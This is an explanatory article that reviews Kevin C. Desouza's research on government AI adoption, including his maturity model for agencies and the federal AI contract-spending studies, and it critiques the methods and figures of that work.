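# Kevin C. Desouza on how governments adopt, buy and govern AI

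## Desouza's career and his case that AI in government differs from AI in business

Kevin C. Desouza is an information systems scholar who studies how public agencies adopt artificial intelligence (AI). He is a professor at the Queensland University of Technology in Australia and a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, D.C. He wrote much of this work with co-authors, chiefly Gregory Dawson of Arizona State University's business school and James Denford. It covers how agencies become able to use AI, how governments buy it and who should govern it.

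Desouza's work on these topics rests on the claim that an AI project in government faces demands that one in a company can often avoid. He came to this view after starting out as a specialist in how firms manage what their employees know.

### From company knowledge to public agencies

Desouza's curriculum vitae (2017) lists a 2006 doctorate from the University of Illinois at Chicago in management information systems, the study of how organisations use computers and data. He had already joined the University of Washington's Information School in December 2005. He moved to Virginia Tech in 2011 and to Arizona State a year later, and began his Brookings fellowship in October 2014. He was still at Arizona State in February 2018 and has since moved to QUT, where he is now Head of the Graduate School of Business and Professor of Business, Technology and Strategy, according to his staff profile,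 *Professor Kevin Desouza*.

Desouza's first field was knowledge management, which tries to keep organisations from losing what their staff know. For example, when an engineer who knows why a certain pump fails every winter retires, the firm loses that knowledge unless somebody has recorded it or learned it from her. In their textbook *Knowledge Management*, Desouza and Paquette (2011) divide the work into creating, organising, transferring and applying knowledge. They give technology an "essential, albeit supporting, role" and hold that the same fundamentals apply to hospitals, government agencies and large corporations.

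AI entered this field early, largely through expert systems. *Knowledge Networking* explains that developers draw out what a human expert knows, codify it and store it in a computer, which less expert people then consult through a question-and-answer interface. Desouza (2002), in *Managing Knowledge with Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction with Guidelines for Nonspecialists*, set out to explain such techniques to managers without technical training. Praeger published the book on 30 July 2002, four years before his doctorate. (The date and imprint come from a bookseller's record; his 2017 curriculum vitae names only four of his nine books and omits this one.) The publisher's synopsis describes an introduction to knowledge management combined with a plain account of AI. Desouza argued that firms would come to trade knowledge like physical goods, that they had to exploit what they already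 knew to survive, and that AI could make them much more productive. He was then a consultant as well as a researcher. Kogan Page's *Kevin C Desouza*, a publisher's biography, records that he had directed the think tank of a strategy consulting firm.

His research moved gradually towards government. In 2010 he and Sandeep Purao published a study of how stakeholders felt over time about an agency-wide change at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. A paper on technology in the 2010 census followed in 2012, and one on Challenge.gov, the federal site for prize competitions, in 2013. By 2016 he was writing with Dawson and Denford on how US state governments manage innovation in information technology (IT). As in his company work, he was interested in large systems and the people who have to live with them.

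Desouza first took up AI in government as a subject of its own that October, in Brookings' *How can cognitive computing improve public services?* (2016). "Cognitive computing" was then a term for systems that learn from data and human experts and offer people hypotheses or recommendations. The commentary is "cautiously optimistic" about them and names obstacles that recur in nearly everything Desouza has written since: agencies keep their data in separate silos, each builds its own systems, and purchasing rules assume that a supplier delivers a finished product, which does not fit a system that goes on learning after delivery. A follow-up, Brookings' *Key public policy issues for cognitive computing systems*, describes an early success in South Bend, Indiana, where such systems found better routes for untreated wastewater and spared the city a $120 million overhaul of its treatment works.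 It also raises the question of how anyone would audit such a system or know when it had learned enough to go into service.

### The organisations behind the work

The two organisations that published most of this early work both take money from technology companies. Brookings describes its funders only as a "diverse array" and says the views in each publication are its authors' alone. A note under the follow-up commentary discloses that Google is a donor. The same commentary quotes a Google executive, Mustafa Suleyman, on the need for public engagement with AI.

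The IBM Center for The Business of Government, which commissions and publishes reports on public management, has much closer ties to a seller. IBM funds the Center and sells technology and consulting to governments. *Digital Government Rising* (2020), published by NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, lists the Center's executive director, Daniel Chenok, under IBM Global Business Services, the company's consulting arm. IBM pitched "cognitive computing" to governments in much the same language Desouza was using, and the 2016 Brookings commentary takes its definition of the term from IBM researchers and one of its examples from an IBM project in Helsinki. More recently, IBM's *Government in the AI era* told officials that inaction on AI is "an unacceptable risk".

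Desouza wrote reports for the IBM Center for The Business of Government on prize competitions in 2012, big data in 2014 and IT metrics in 2015, and the Center lists several more on AI. Chenok has published and promoted his work. He presented Desouza's 2018 report to officials in the trade press, in Route Fifty's *How Agencies Can Effectively Implement Artificial Intelligence*, and signed the foreword to Desouza's *Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* with a partner from IBM's consulting arm. He is also the third author of the 2020 article that gives Desouza's fullest account of how government differs from business. Desouza also advises companies. On his *About Me* page, he mentions work for an unnamed "global tech leader" and for a management consulting firm on national AI strategies.

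The affiliations give readers reason to want outside support wherever the advice coincides with something IBM sells. They are public, and they aren't evidence that IBM shaped a finding.

### The 2018 report

The Center released *Delivering Artificial Intelligence in Government* on 28 February 2018. In it, Desouza (2018) asked how agencies could apply what companies had already learned, and drew on projects in federal, state, local and foreign governments. The report defines its subject broadly to include every step from designing a cognitive computing or machine learning system to evaluating it, as long as the aim is to run public agencies better. Its advice covers technology and data, workforce, and risk management, and it ends with a maturity model, a scale of stages that agencies can use to judge their own progress.

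On technology and data, Desouza told agencies to upgrade their infrastructure with the help of cloud computing, to look for applications where they already hold a lot of data, and to set up data governance, meaning rules about who keeps, checks and may use that data. This part of his advice is the closest to IBM's business and the easiest to find outside evidence on. Government Executive (2024) cites a figure from the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that 80% of the annual $100 billion federal IT budget goes on operating and maintaining existing systems. That share includes systems in good order, so it overstates the burden of the old ones, but it leaves little for anything new. MeriTalk's *Feds Struggle to Scale AI Amid Legacy Tech, Skills Gaps, Survey Finds* reports on a 2026 survey of federal leaders by EY, a consulting firm that, like IBM, sells to governments.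 In that survey, 48% named the difficulty of fitting AI to existing IT as a major barrier. Respondents also graded their own agencies generously, with 81% giving an A or a B for updating old systems, though only 22% said the transformation was complete.

Desouza recommended training staff to use AI, introducing it in small working pieces over short cycles (the "agile" method) and redesigning work around the new tool. Independent research supports this emphasis on people. In *Managing Artificial Intelligence Deployment in the Public Sector*, Campion, Hernandez and colleagues (2020) found that most difficulties arose during implementation and involved skills, culture and resistance to sharing information.

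On risk, the report favours AI that supports human decisions over AI that replaces them, and calls for transparency, security, auditability and citizen involvement. Desouza also wanted agencies to work with universities, industry and other parts of government. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *How Can Agencies Effectively Implement Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) quotes his closing sentence, which lists "modern technologies" and collaboration with the private sector among the things leaders must promote.

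Except for the advice to involve citizens, the report's recommendations would suit a bank or any other large organisation with old computers and valuable data. This is unsurprising because the report set out to borrow from business, but it means that the argument that government is different had to come from elsewhere.

### Four domains, two sectors

Two years later, Desouza, Dawson and Chenok (2020) published *Designing, developing, and deploying artificial intelligence systems* in *Business Horizons*, a management journal of Indiana University's Kelley School of Business. They offered companies lessons from government, reversing the usual direction of advice. They present these lessons as reflections on six years of projects in healthcare, law enforcement, defence, finance and other fields. The paper therefore relies on practitioners' testimony, not a systematic comparison of matched public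 and private projects.

The opening part of the 2020 *Business Horizons* article, reprinted by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, lists what sets public projects apart. These projects must deal with policy, legal and social questions that a company might avoid. They must serve the public good, satisfy groups whose aims conflict, and make decisions that are transparent and fair. Because taxpayers pay for them, they also face regular outside scrutiny. Desouza and his co-authors concede that each item on the list applies to almost any organisation and that only the combination is unique to government. They then examine data, technology, organisation and environment at each phase of a project.

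An organisation must first ask whether its data are available, accessible and fit to analyse, and then whether they carry a bias that the AI system will learn. The paper's example is New York City, where a 2018 law created a task force to examine the systems that help the city allocate police officers, firefighters, public housing and food stamps. The original bill would also have made agencies publish the source code of any new system and simulate its performance on data that New Yorkers supplied, but lawmakers dropped that part. A company's model can learn the same bias from the same kind of records, but the public argument over whether residents may inspect the code is specific to government.

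**Technology.** In 2018 a New York start-up released an open-source tool that checks whether an algorithm favours or penalises a given trait at a statistically significant rate. The tool points out the bias to the developer but does not remove it, and it is not specific to government or business. The authors do see a contrast in how the two sectors choose outside partners. In the part on design, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government posted on 31 January 2020, they write that governments tend to minimise risk while companies put value first. They also warn that an organisation that outsources too much will pay heavily for support later, and suspect that companies are more exposed to this risk. That suspicion is doubtful. According to *AI in government*, a paper from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, contractors do most federal IT work, so agencies also risk losing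 the expertise to check and repair what they have bought.

**Organisation.** Few organisations have the necessary skills in-house. Some governments have responded by changing how they buy, and may ask bidders to complete a "sprint", a short burst of real development work, instead of submitting a written or oral proposal. The agency then judges working software and can buy a system piece by piece. The authors expected this to lower the risk of AI projects "dramatically", but that was a forecast. In the part on development, which the IBM Center for The Business of Government posted a week later, they acknowledge that they knew of no government that had yet used the approach for an AI system. They add that public managers find it harder to assess their own organisation, because many have spent long careers in government and have little to compare it with. This is plausible but rests on the authors'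 impressions.

**Environment** means what others in the same line of work are doing. North Carolina uses chatbots for the basic questions that make up about 90% of calls to its help centre. Another state that wants to do the same can ask how it went, whereas a retailer has to guess how a competitor's project went. This gives government an advantage, but a limited one, because agencies that talk freely about a project may still refuse to hand over the data it needs. Campion and colleagues found this reluctance to share information among the main obstacles, and the University at Albany's *Exploring the Role of AI in Government* attributes it to worries about privacy and security and to partners who expect different things from a project.

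### Which constraints belong to government alone

Many of the difficulties Desouza lists are common to any large organisation. When IBM surveyed executives in 2018 about barriers to AI, 63% named a shortage of skills, 60% regulatory constraints and 55% legal, security or privacy concerns about data. IBM is a vendor, but it has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much its corporate customers resemble government departments. Old systems, scattered data, biased training records and scarce specialists have more to do with an organisation's size and age than with public ownership.

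Of the differences that remain, the strongest is coercion. Chicago built an algorithm to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. Desouza, Dawson and Chenok cite a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that the algorithm's list worked less well than an ordinary most-wanted list and drew police attention to innocent people. When a retailer misjudges a customer, it loses a sale and the customer can go elsewhere, but a resident wrongly singled out by the police cannot choose another police force.

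The measure of success also differs. The authors suggest counting four kinds of gain: savings in the process, more effective output, better outcomes for the people served, and stronger relations with other organisations. They recommend this to companies too, but a company may count only the first two if its owners are content. A government agency must also show that it treated people equally, protected the vulnerable and followed the law.

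Reporting duties add to agencies' work. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, a 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to inventory their AI uses, and a 2023 order expanded the requirements for risk assessment and added reporting on systems that affect people's rights or safety.

Government and business also differ in how they handle money, which gets little attention in the 2020 article. A company that saves money with AI keeps it. The Niskanen Center points out that federal budget rules often prevent an agency from doing so, and spending deadlines push agencies to use up their full budgets whatever the work cost. With cloud computing, for example, infrastructure prices fell but government spending rarely did.

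## The six-part test of whether an agency is ready for AI

Desouza meant the maturity model at the end of *Delivering artificial intelligence in government* as a starting point. In the 2021 version, he lists six things an agency needs, describes five levels for each, and gives a rule for combining the six ratings into one.

The format goes back to Philip Crosby, who published one of the first maturity models in 1979. His model covered quality management and also had six elements and five levels, from "uncertainty" to "certainty".

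Desouza revised his model over three years while studying how agencies used chatbots, machine learning and robotic process automation (software that carries out repetitive clerical steps). He showed a draft to public sector professionals who knew information systems well, revised it again, and sent it to a final group of executives, academics and consultants. He thanks six readers by name, including Dawson, but doesn't say how many people reviewed the model or what they changed. The IBM Center for The Business of Government (2021) presented the result that September as a fine-tuning of the first model. Experienced reviewers can spot a missing element or an unrealistic step, but their approval isn't evidence that agencies with higher ratings run better projects.

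The six elements of the 2021 model cover three of the four domains in the 2020 article by Desouza and colleagues. The model has no element for the fourth domain, the environment, and this omission matters when the model is applied to federal data.

### The six elements

Three elements are technical. "Big data" covers whether an agency knows what data it holds, can combine them across systems, and has rules on their quality, risks and sharing. Desouza found that most agencies had only a limited view of their own data and that agencies commonly had no governance rules. "AI systems" are the software and computing that turn data into results, together with the agency's ways of acquiring and connecting them. "Analytical capacity" is staff who know data science, statistics, service design and the relevant law, and an organisation that puts their skills to use.

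The other three are organisational. "Innovation climate" is the agency's willingness to experiment and accept that some trials will fail. "Governance and ethical frameworks" set out who is accountable for a system, guard against bias and harm, and help people harmed by a system get redress. One of Desouza's examples is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about an agency's use of algorithms and data. "Strategic visioning" means leaders build AI into long-term plans, fund it beyond one political cycle and measure what it achieves. For an automation tool, they would count the staff time it frees as well as its errors.

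### How an agency moves up

An agency moves up a level by overcoming the limits of its current one and checking that it is ready for the next. The table summarizes the five levels and the main steps Desouza recommends.

| Level | State of the agency | Main steps to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | No plan, data of unknown quality, a few enthusiasts working alone | Find and validate datasets; take stock of staff skills; try low-risk prototypes; hold hackathons (short programming contests); set up a task force on governance |
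| Experimentation | Pilot projects with one-off funding and preliminary ethical rules | Adopt data governance; train staff; form outside alliances; establish accountability; devise metrics |
| Planning and deployment | First working systems, supportive leaders, formal rules that staff apply unevenly | Finalise the rules; record lessons across the agency; balance in-house and outside development; set up a committee to choose projects |
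| Scaling and learning | Repeatable processes, mandatory rules, long-term funding | Extend rules and processes to the whole agency; require training; keep only the metrics linked to success |
| Enterprise-wide transformation | AI is routine, and the agency manages its projects as a portfolio | Keep monitoring and updating |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics adopted AI gradually. It collects data on workplace injuries from about 200,000 businesses a year, and staff used to code every occupation and injury by hand. In 2014 the bureau used AI for the easiest codes, those for occupations, and the software assigned 5% of all codes. By 2016 it assigned nearly half, including harder ones, and was more accurate than the human coders, who could then concentrate on complicated cases.

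Desouza doesn't rate the bureau, or any other agency he describes, on all six elements. The levels also aren't clearly separated, so two people could easily rate the same agency differently. He discusses a trial of self-driving trolleys in Bryan, Texas, under planning and deployment, but calls it typical of experimentation. In the model's full table, agencies decide mainly on risk at first, then on cost, then on benefits, but his recommendations put cost before risk.

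A more serious weakness is that governance rules become mandatory only at scaling and learning. An agency already has systems in service before that, at planning and deployment, where the table describes its use of the rules as "often sporadic" and its accountability as "uneven". This may well be how agencies behave, but an agency that treats the table as a plan could let software help decide benefit claims before the rules are mandatory.

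### The weakest element sets the rating

Under Desouza's scoring rule, an agency's overall maturity is its lowest level on any of the six elements. He names the levels without numbering them, but if we number them from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (enterprise-wide transformation), an agency at level 5 on five elements and level 1 on the sixth is at level 1 overall.

Suppose an agency rates 4 for big data, 4 for AI systems, 3 for analytical capacity, 3 for innovation climate, 1 for governance and ethical frameworks, and 3 for strategic visioning. The scores add up to 18 and average 3, which would put the agency at planning and deployment. Under Desouza's rule it rates 1, because:

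overall maturity = min(4, 4, 3, 3, 1, 3) = 1

More spending on data could raise the average but would leave the rating at 1. Raising governance to 3 would bring the rating to 3, so the agency should spend on governance next. The first step doesn't have to cost much, because experimentation requires only a preliminary ethical framework and accountability within the pilot teams. Once governance reached 3, the agency would have four elements at 3 and would have to improve all four to reach 4.

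The rule makes sense when an agency needs every element and none can substitute for another. An agency with good data must still tell wrongly refused claimants where to appeal. The rule makes less sense when an agency can buy what it lacks. An agency with two data scientists may run a sound project if a vendor supplies the rest of the team. Desouza's table allows for this at planning and deployment by counting alliances that give an agency outside analysts when it needs them. A 3 for analytical capacity could therefore mean a strong permanent staff or a contract that ends next year. Desouza also warns agencies to keep some development in-house, citing the outsourcing of data centres in the 1990s.

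Taking the minimum also makes the rating sensitive to mistakes. Suppose an agency's true level is 3 on every element, and assessors have a one-in-five chance of rating each element a level too low. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one low score is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. The agency would probably be rated 2 and might spend money on a weakness it didn't have. A single rating also hides differences between projects. A chatbot that gives out office hours needs much less oversight than a system that picks people for investigation.

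For these reasons, the six scores are more useful than the overall rating. Desouza wants agencies to assess the elements individually and together, and to invest to suit their circumstances. A small agency with one modest project has no obvious need to reach the highest level.

### Two failures and the missing test

Desouza cites two failed projects as evidence that agencies suffer when they neglect one of the six elements. One agency spent significant time and money on a data science unit, which built two AI tools. The agency did not put similar effort into creating an ethical framework for using data, and it never deployed either tool. The other example came from a city manager, whose city planned to try robotic process automation but had not prepared its workforce to take part. Staff feared that the software would replace them, and the city abandoned the project with morale lower than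 before.

These cases show that good technical work can go to waste for organisational reasons, but not how often this happens or that the missing element was the only cause. Desouza gives no names, dates or costs, so outsiders can't check whether the tools worked or whether a budget cut also played a part. To judge the scoring rule, readers would also need to know about agencies that had the same gaps and succeeded. Two anecdotes are far too little evidence for Desouza's claim that an agency which invests without fixing such gaps is "almost certain" to see poor results.

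The city's experience has a later parallel in the federal government. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, presented AI as a means to efficiency and a smaller workforce. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that this made it harder for agencies to adopt AI, despite orders from the top. Desouza's six elements do not clearly cover workers' fear of being replaced, although he does advise agencies to keep staff informed and involved.

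Desouza's report contains no test of whether higher scores predict better results, and there is little evidence on similar models. Lemmik (2024), in *Operationalising an Artificial Intelligence Maturity Model in the Public Sector*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, writes that maturity models in general are rarely validated. Lemmik tried out a different public sector model at Statistics Estonia, the national statistics office, using a self-assessment method and a web-based tool. Lemmik concludes that the model needed to be made more useful, and redesigned and tested at least once more, before other public bodies could adopt it. The pilot examined whether an agency could use such a model, not whether its scores predict results.

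To test the six elements properly, researchers would rate a group of agencies on them, wait a few years, and compare how many of each agency's pilots had entered service and worked. US federal agencies already publish some of the necessary records.

### What federal agencies report

In April 2026, another researcher at Brookings used those records to study AI across the federal government. The study draws on the inventories of AI uses that agencies filed from 2023 to 2025, federal job listings, policy memoranda, public submissions and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies. It doesn't apply Desouza's model, so it offers a partial check on whether he chose the right elements.

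Agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Five large agencies accounted for just over half of the 2025 total, while 11 small agencies reported 60 uses between them. Where agencies gave a project's stage, nearly 60% of uses were still in pilot or pre-deployment. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) similarly conclude from federal contracts that the government is still in an experimental phase.

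The counts are a poor measure of maturity. Agencies report on themselves, the Defense Department is exempt, and clearer instructions probably account for some of the growth. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as uses of AI. Many entries lack a permanent identifier, and Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Anyone testing Desouza's scores against project outcomes would have the same trouble tracking projects from year to year.

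Several bottlenecks that Brookings found match elements of Desouza's test. On analytical capacity, the government has posted more than 56,000 technical job listings since 2016, and fewer than 3% explicitly mention AI skills. The share rose to about 8% in 2024, but the number of such listings has fallen since the workforce cuts of 2025. On innovation climate and leadership, technologists who had expanded successful pilots stressed that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment.

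Governance looks weak as well. Agencies must give details of testing, monitoring and appeals for "high-impact" systems, those whose output is the principal basis for a decision. In 2025 they left out some required information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems already in use, though an incomplete form doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Two Justice Department offices gave different risk ratings to what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. At the "planning and deployment" level of Desouza's table, agencies follow rules only in part. Under his scoring rule, an agency in that position could rate no higher, however many systems it ran.

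Other obstacles lie largely beyond an agency's control. Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year, so agencies must forecast their AI needs long in advance. Approval to collect feedback from the public can take six to nine months. Brookings also lists public distrust of AI, as well as security authorisations and purchasing rules designed for software that seldom changes. Desouza discusses budgets and slow purchasing, but he places them inside his elements, as if each agency could fix them itself. An agency that rates poorly because of a rule Congress wrote can't raise its score by spending more on the weak element. The 2020 article considers what an agency's peers are doing, but a broader element for the environment would have shown which obstacles are outside the agency's control.

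The study also casts doubt on one of Desouza's claims. He wrote in 2021 that public agencies tend to build AI themselves while companies rent it, and that building is costly and often infeasible for the latest technology. Contractors worked, alone or with agency staff, on about 63% of the more than 1,600 federal uses with information on who developed them, and on 72% of fully deployed systems. These figures show that agencies rely heavily on outside suppliers, but not that they rent finished products, since a contractor may build a system to order. Desouza's advice would also push agencies toward outside suppliers, as would IBM's interest as a seller.

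### When agencies buy ready-made models

The 2021 model predates the spread of generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. Desouza foresaw part of its use, describing software that drafts documents from data and a Japanese ministry's system for drafting replies to citizens' enquiries. But the excerpt from the model that the IBM Center's magazine printed in 2024 had the same six elements and five levels, and did not mention generative AI.

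His closest later work on the subject is a study of AI chatbots in local government, by a team that included Desouza, Sajani Senadheera and Tan Yigitcanlar (QUT, 2024). The team examined the chatbots' uses, benefits and risks and how people view them. Senadheera said the technology could greatly improve communication between citizens and local governments. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Navigating Generative AI in Government* (2025) is by Alexander Richter of the Wellington School of Business, so its advice does not indicate Desouza's views.

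The 2021 model's implications for ready-made systems must therefore be inferred. Its early steps are to find good datasets, make prototypes and then recruit people to develop them, which suits an agency that builds its own systems. An agency that licenses a finished language model can skip much of this, because the supplier has already collected the training data and built the system. It could give the tool to all its staff while its own data and analytical capacity remained at the ad hoc level. For the technical elements, the lowest score is thus a weaker guide to whether such an agency can start.

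The agency would still need some of the skills on Desouza's list, such as testing a system in many situations, auditing it regularly and guarding against malicious inputs. The organisational elements become more urgent, because a supplier can deliver a working model within weeks but can't decide who in the agency answers for its mistakes. Desouza's lowest level already includes staff who set up AI systems without their managers' knowledge. Ready-made tools make that easier, and if an agency waits until it is scaling up to make its rules mandatory, its staff may already have been using AI for years.

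## What federal contracts show about how government buys AI

Contractors build or supply much of the AI that US agencies use, and most of these purchases leave a public record. Desouza, Dawson and Denford have used the records to find out which agencies buy AI, from whom and for how much. Brookings published their first analysis, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, in 2022, and follow-ups appeared in 2024 and 2026.

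For all three studies, they used Leadership Connect, a company with a large repository of federal contracts, and took every contract whose description included "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They sorted the contracts by agency, vendor and industry code and, in 2026, by type of contract.

Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, distinguished two measures of contract value. "Funds obligated" is the money the government has legally committed to pay under a contract. "Potential value" is the most the contract could be worth if the agency used every option and order under it. Suppose an agency signs a contract that lets it order up to $15 million of software over five years, and its first order is for $2 million. Funds obligated are $2 million and potential value is $15 million. If the agency places no more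 orders, it will not spend the other $13 million.

The table gives both series, with the periods as Denford and colleagues date them in the 2026 study.

| Study | Period | Contracts | Funds obligated | Potential value | Obligated as share of potential | Defense Department's share of potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million | 74% | 76% |
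| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | 15% | 95% |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | 8% | 98.9% |

### Commitments and ceilings

Across the three studies, the potential value of contracts grew about 259-fold and the funds obligated grew about 28-fold. The share of potential value that agencies had obligated fell from 74% (261 ÷ 355) to 15% and then to 8%. Between the 2024 and 2026 studies, potential value rose by about $87 billion and obligations by $6.5 billion, or roughly 7 cents for each extra dollar of potential value. The headline growth of 1,912% is therefore mostly growth in what agencies might buy, although obligations also rose nearly elevenfold over the same period. The 8% share will probably rise, because agencies have had less time to place orders under recent contracts.

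Most of the jump in the 2024 study came from contracts under which agencies had not committed any money. There were 226 with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million, and together they account for $4.14 billion of the $4.56 billion in potential value. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials set each ceiling at the most they had authority to sign for, so that money could follow later.

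That leaves $421 million in ceilings for all the other contracts, yet agencies had obligated $675 million. A contract's obligations shouldn't exceed its ceiling, so the two totals can't cover exactly the same contracts. Some records may have listed an obligated amount but no ceiling. The 15% is therefore a rough figure.

Ceilings also exaggerate the Defense Department's dominance. Will Henshall, who covered the 2024 study for *TIME*, reports that the department's actual commitments rose from $190 million to $557 million. Its share of committed money rose from 73% to 83%, while its share of potential value rose from 76% to 95%. The other agencies, whose spending Larson and colleagues call a "rounding error", accounted for about a sixth of the money committed.

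The same problem affects the claim that agencies had moved from experimenting with AI to putting it to work. Larson and colleagues based this partly on industry codes. Nearly all the early contracts were for professional, scientific and technical services, which include research. In the new contracts, information services had a higher potential value than professional services, $2.2 billion against $1.9 billion. But agencies had committed $366 million to professional services and only $17 million to information services.

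### Errors and gaps in the figures

Some comparisons between years mix running totals with new contracts. Larson and colleagues report that the Defense Department's contracts grew from 254 to 657 "in the last year", but their sample had only 489 new contracts from all agencies. The 657 must be a running total out of 961 contracts (472 earlier ones plus 489 new ones), so there were 403 new defence contracts. The 2026 study compares the 657 with 1,319, which it describes as new contracts only. The comparable figures are 254, 403 and 1,319.

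The periods differ in length, and the authors date one of them in two ways. In 2024 they described the new contracts as covering one year, to August 2023, but in 2026 they described the same contracts as covering about 20 months. The latest batch covers 30 months, although they sometimes call it the "2026 budget". Funds obligated per month rose about sevenfold using the 20-month period and about fourfold using the one-year period. If the $675 million is also a running total, the rise was steeper.

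The baseline also changed between studies. The 2022 study reported 663 contracts, 504 of them with a dollar value, and over $1 billion in spending on professional services alone. Its largest contract was worth $192 million. For the same period, the later studies report 472 contracts with a potential value of $355 million, and they don't explain the change. Measured from the original $1 billion, potential value would have risen by at most about 360% by 2024, rather than nearly 1,200%.

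Denford and colleagues write that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose 1,605%, from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion, but the correct figure is about 2,000%. Their paragraph on industry codes repeats the dollar amounts from 2024, which add up to $4.1 billion, so its conclusion that two codes make up 98% of federal AI spending cannot be true of a $91.8 billion total.

The keyword search may have picked up contracts that weren't for AI because their descriptions named a vendor with "AI" in its name. In the 2022 study, only three vendors had more than five contracts: AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. By the count in the 2024 study, AI Solutions held 69 of the 472 early contracts, about one in seven, and AI Signal Research was the top vendor by potential value. Without the descriptions, nobody can tell how many of these contracts were for AI. No firm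 had more than four of the new contracts in 2024, so any such errors would mainly have inflated the early figures and made later growth look smaller than it was.

The search also misses contracts whose descriptions don't mention AI by name, such as one for "machine learning" or an older contract under which an agency orders new AI work. An independent count suggests these gaps are large. Deltek, a company that sells market research to government contractors, reports in *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) that AI obligations totalled $5.6 billion over the three fiscal years to September 2024. That is about $1.9 billion a year, several times the rate in the 2024 study. Obligations rose only 6% over the three years. Defence made up 72% of the total and barely grew, while civilian spending rose 20%.

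Deltek included orders under existing programmes, so its count and the Brookings count measure different things. Its data also end too early to show whether there was a surge in 2025 and 2026. But for the years both counts cover, Deltek found a market that was already large and growing slowly, with civilian agencies as significant buyers. The Brookings series is better evidence of how fast agencies are signing new contracts labelled as AI than of how much they spend on AI.

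### Who sells AI to the government, and on what terms

In the 2022 study, 245 of 307 vendors of professional services had a single contract, and many were small firms close to the agency they served. Its authors expected large contractors to move in, and they did. Palantir, which had no contracts in the early data, was the top vendor by potential value in 2024, and Booz Allen Hamilton, Accenture and Lockheed Martin were expanding. In a summary on IBM's website, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, by Dawson, Denford and Desouza, names Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the firms that now dominate. IBM has an interest here, since the 2022 study lists it among the large contractors trying to enter this market.

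About 87% of vendors have only one or two contracts. The authors regard this mix of a few giants and many small suppliers as healthy. Small-business set-asides, contracts for which only small firms may compete, were about 34% of the total. Of the 1,743 contracts, 12 were set aside for small firms owned by disabled veterans, and the authors found one or two set aside for small firms owned by women. These figures don't show how many contracts such firms won in open competition.

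More contracts now have a firm fixed price, which the authors take as a sign that agencies and vendors understand the work well enough to price it in advance. The change could equally reflect a shift toward ready-made products, because a software licence has a list price even if the buyer barely understands the software. Most of the potential value is in contracts that set a price separately for each order. This suits an agency that doesn't yet know what it will need, and helps explain why contract ceilings are so much higher than the amounts committed.

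Agencies most often awarded contracts through open competition, but they awarded a significant number without any. Denford and colleagues infer that officials believed only one firm could do the work, and call this a sign of an immature market. Officials may also have skipped competition to save time, since a normal purchase takes so long.

### From "chaotic" to "experimental"

In 2022 the authors called the federal market "much more chaotic than desirable". They thought that letting "a thousand flowers bloom", as the government was doing, was sensible for managing risk but slow, and they feared that agencies kept relearning the same lessons. They contrasted this with China, whose government could pick a few promising projects and fund them heavily. Their main recommendation was to give more power to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which Congress had created in 2020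 to coordinate federal work on AI.

In 2024 they saw a shift to implementation, but repeated the sentence about chaos word for word and again asked for better coordination. In Federal News Network's *Lots of talk about AI, but are agencies spending money on it?*, Dawson said the Defense Department was "unquestionably doing it right". He admitted that the authors could not tell what civilian agencies were using AI for, but expected a dramatic change in those agencies within 18 months. The potential value of civilian contracts did grow, from about $240 million to roughly $1.1 billion, but the value of defence contracts grew much faster.

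By 2026 they described the market as maturing but still experimental. They asked how civilian agencies could build their abilities with such a small share of the money, warned against neglecting firms owned by women and disabled veterans, and wanted agreed limits on military AI.

The labels are hard to test. The authors took large contracts as a sign of maturity and small ones as a sign of experimentation, and each study found plenty of at least one kind. They never say what pattern would show that the market had matured. Their reason for urgency has also weakened. In 2022 they wrote that the US trailed China "by a substantial margin", but in 2026 they wrote that the US may lead the world in developing AI.

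### What auditors found inside the purchases

Contract totals can't show whether agencies buy well. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a study of 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs (VA) and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. Auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials responsible. They chose the cases for variety, so the results don't describe federal purchasing as a whole.

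Officials at all four agencies, and at the Commerce Department, reported six common difficulties:

- finding technical experts to write requirements and judge bids
- securing rights to data and intellectual property
- buying fast enough to keep up with the technology
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing systems before and after purchase
- working out what AI will cost

The Army turned down proposals for targeting software priced at about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year across the fleet in licence fees alone. The federal disaster agency bought software that assesses storm damage from aerial images, but could not share the output with state partners because it had not secured the rights when it signed the contract. Senior VA leaders said awarding a contract under the standard purchasing rules can take two years.

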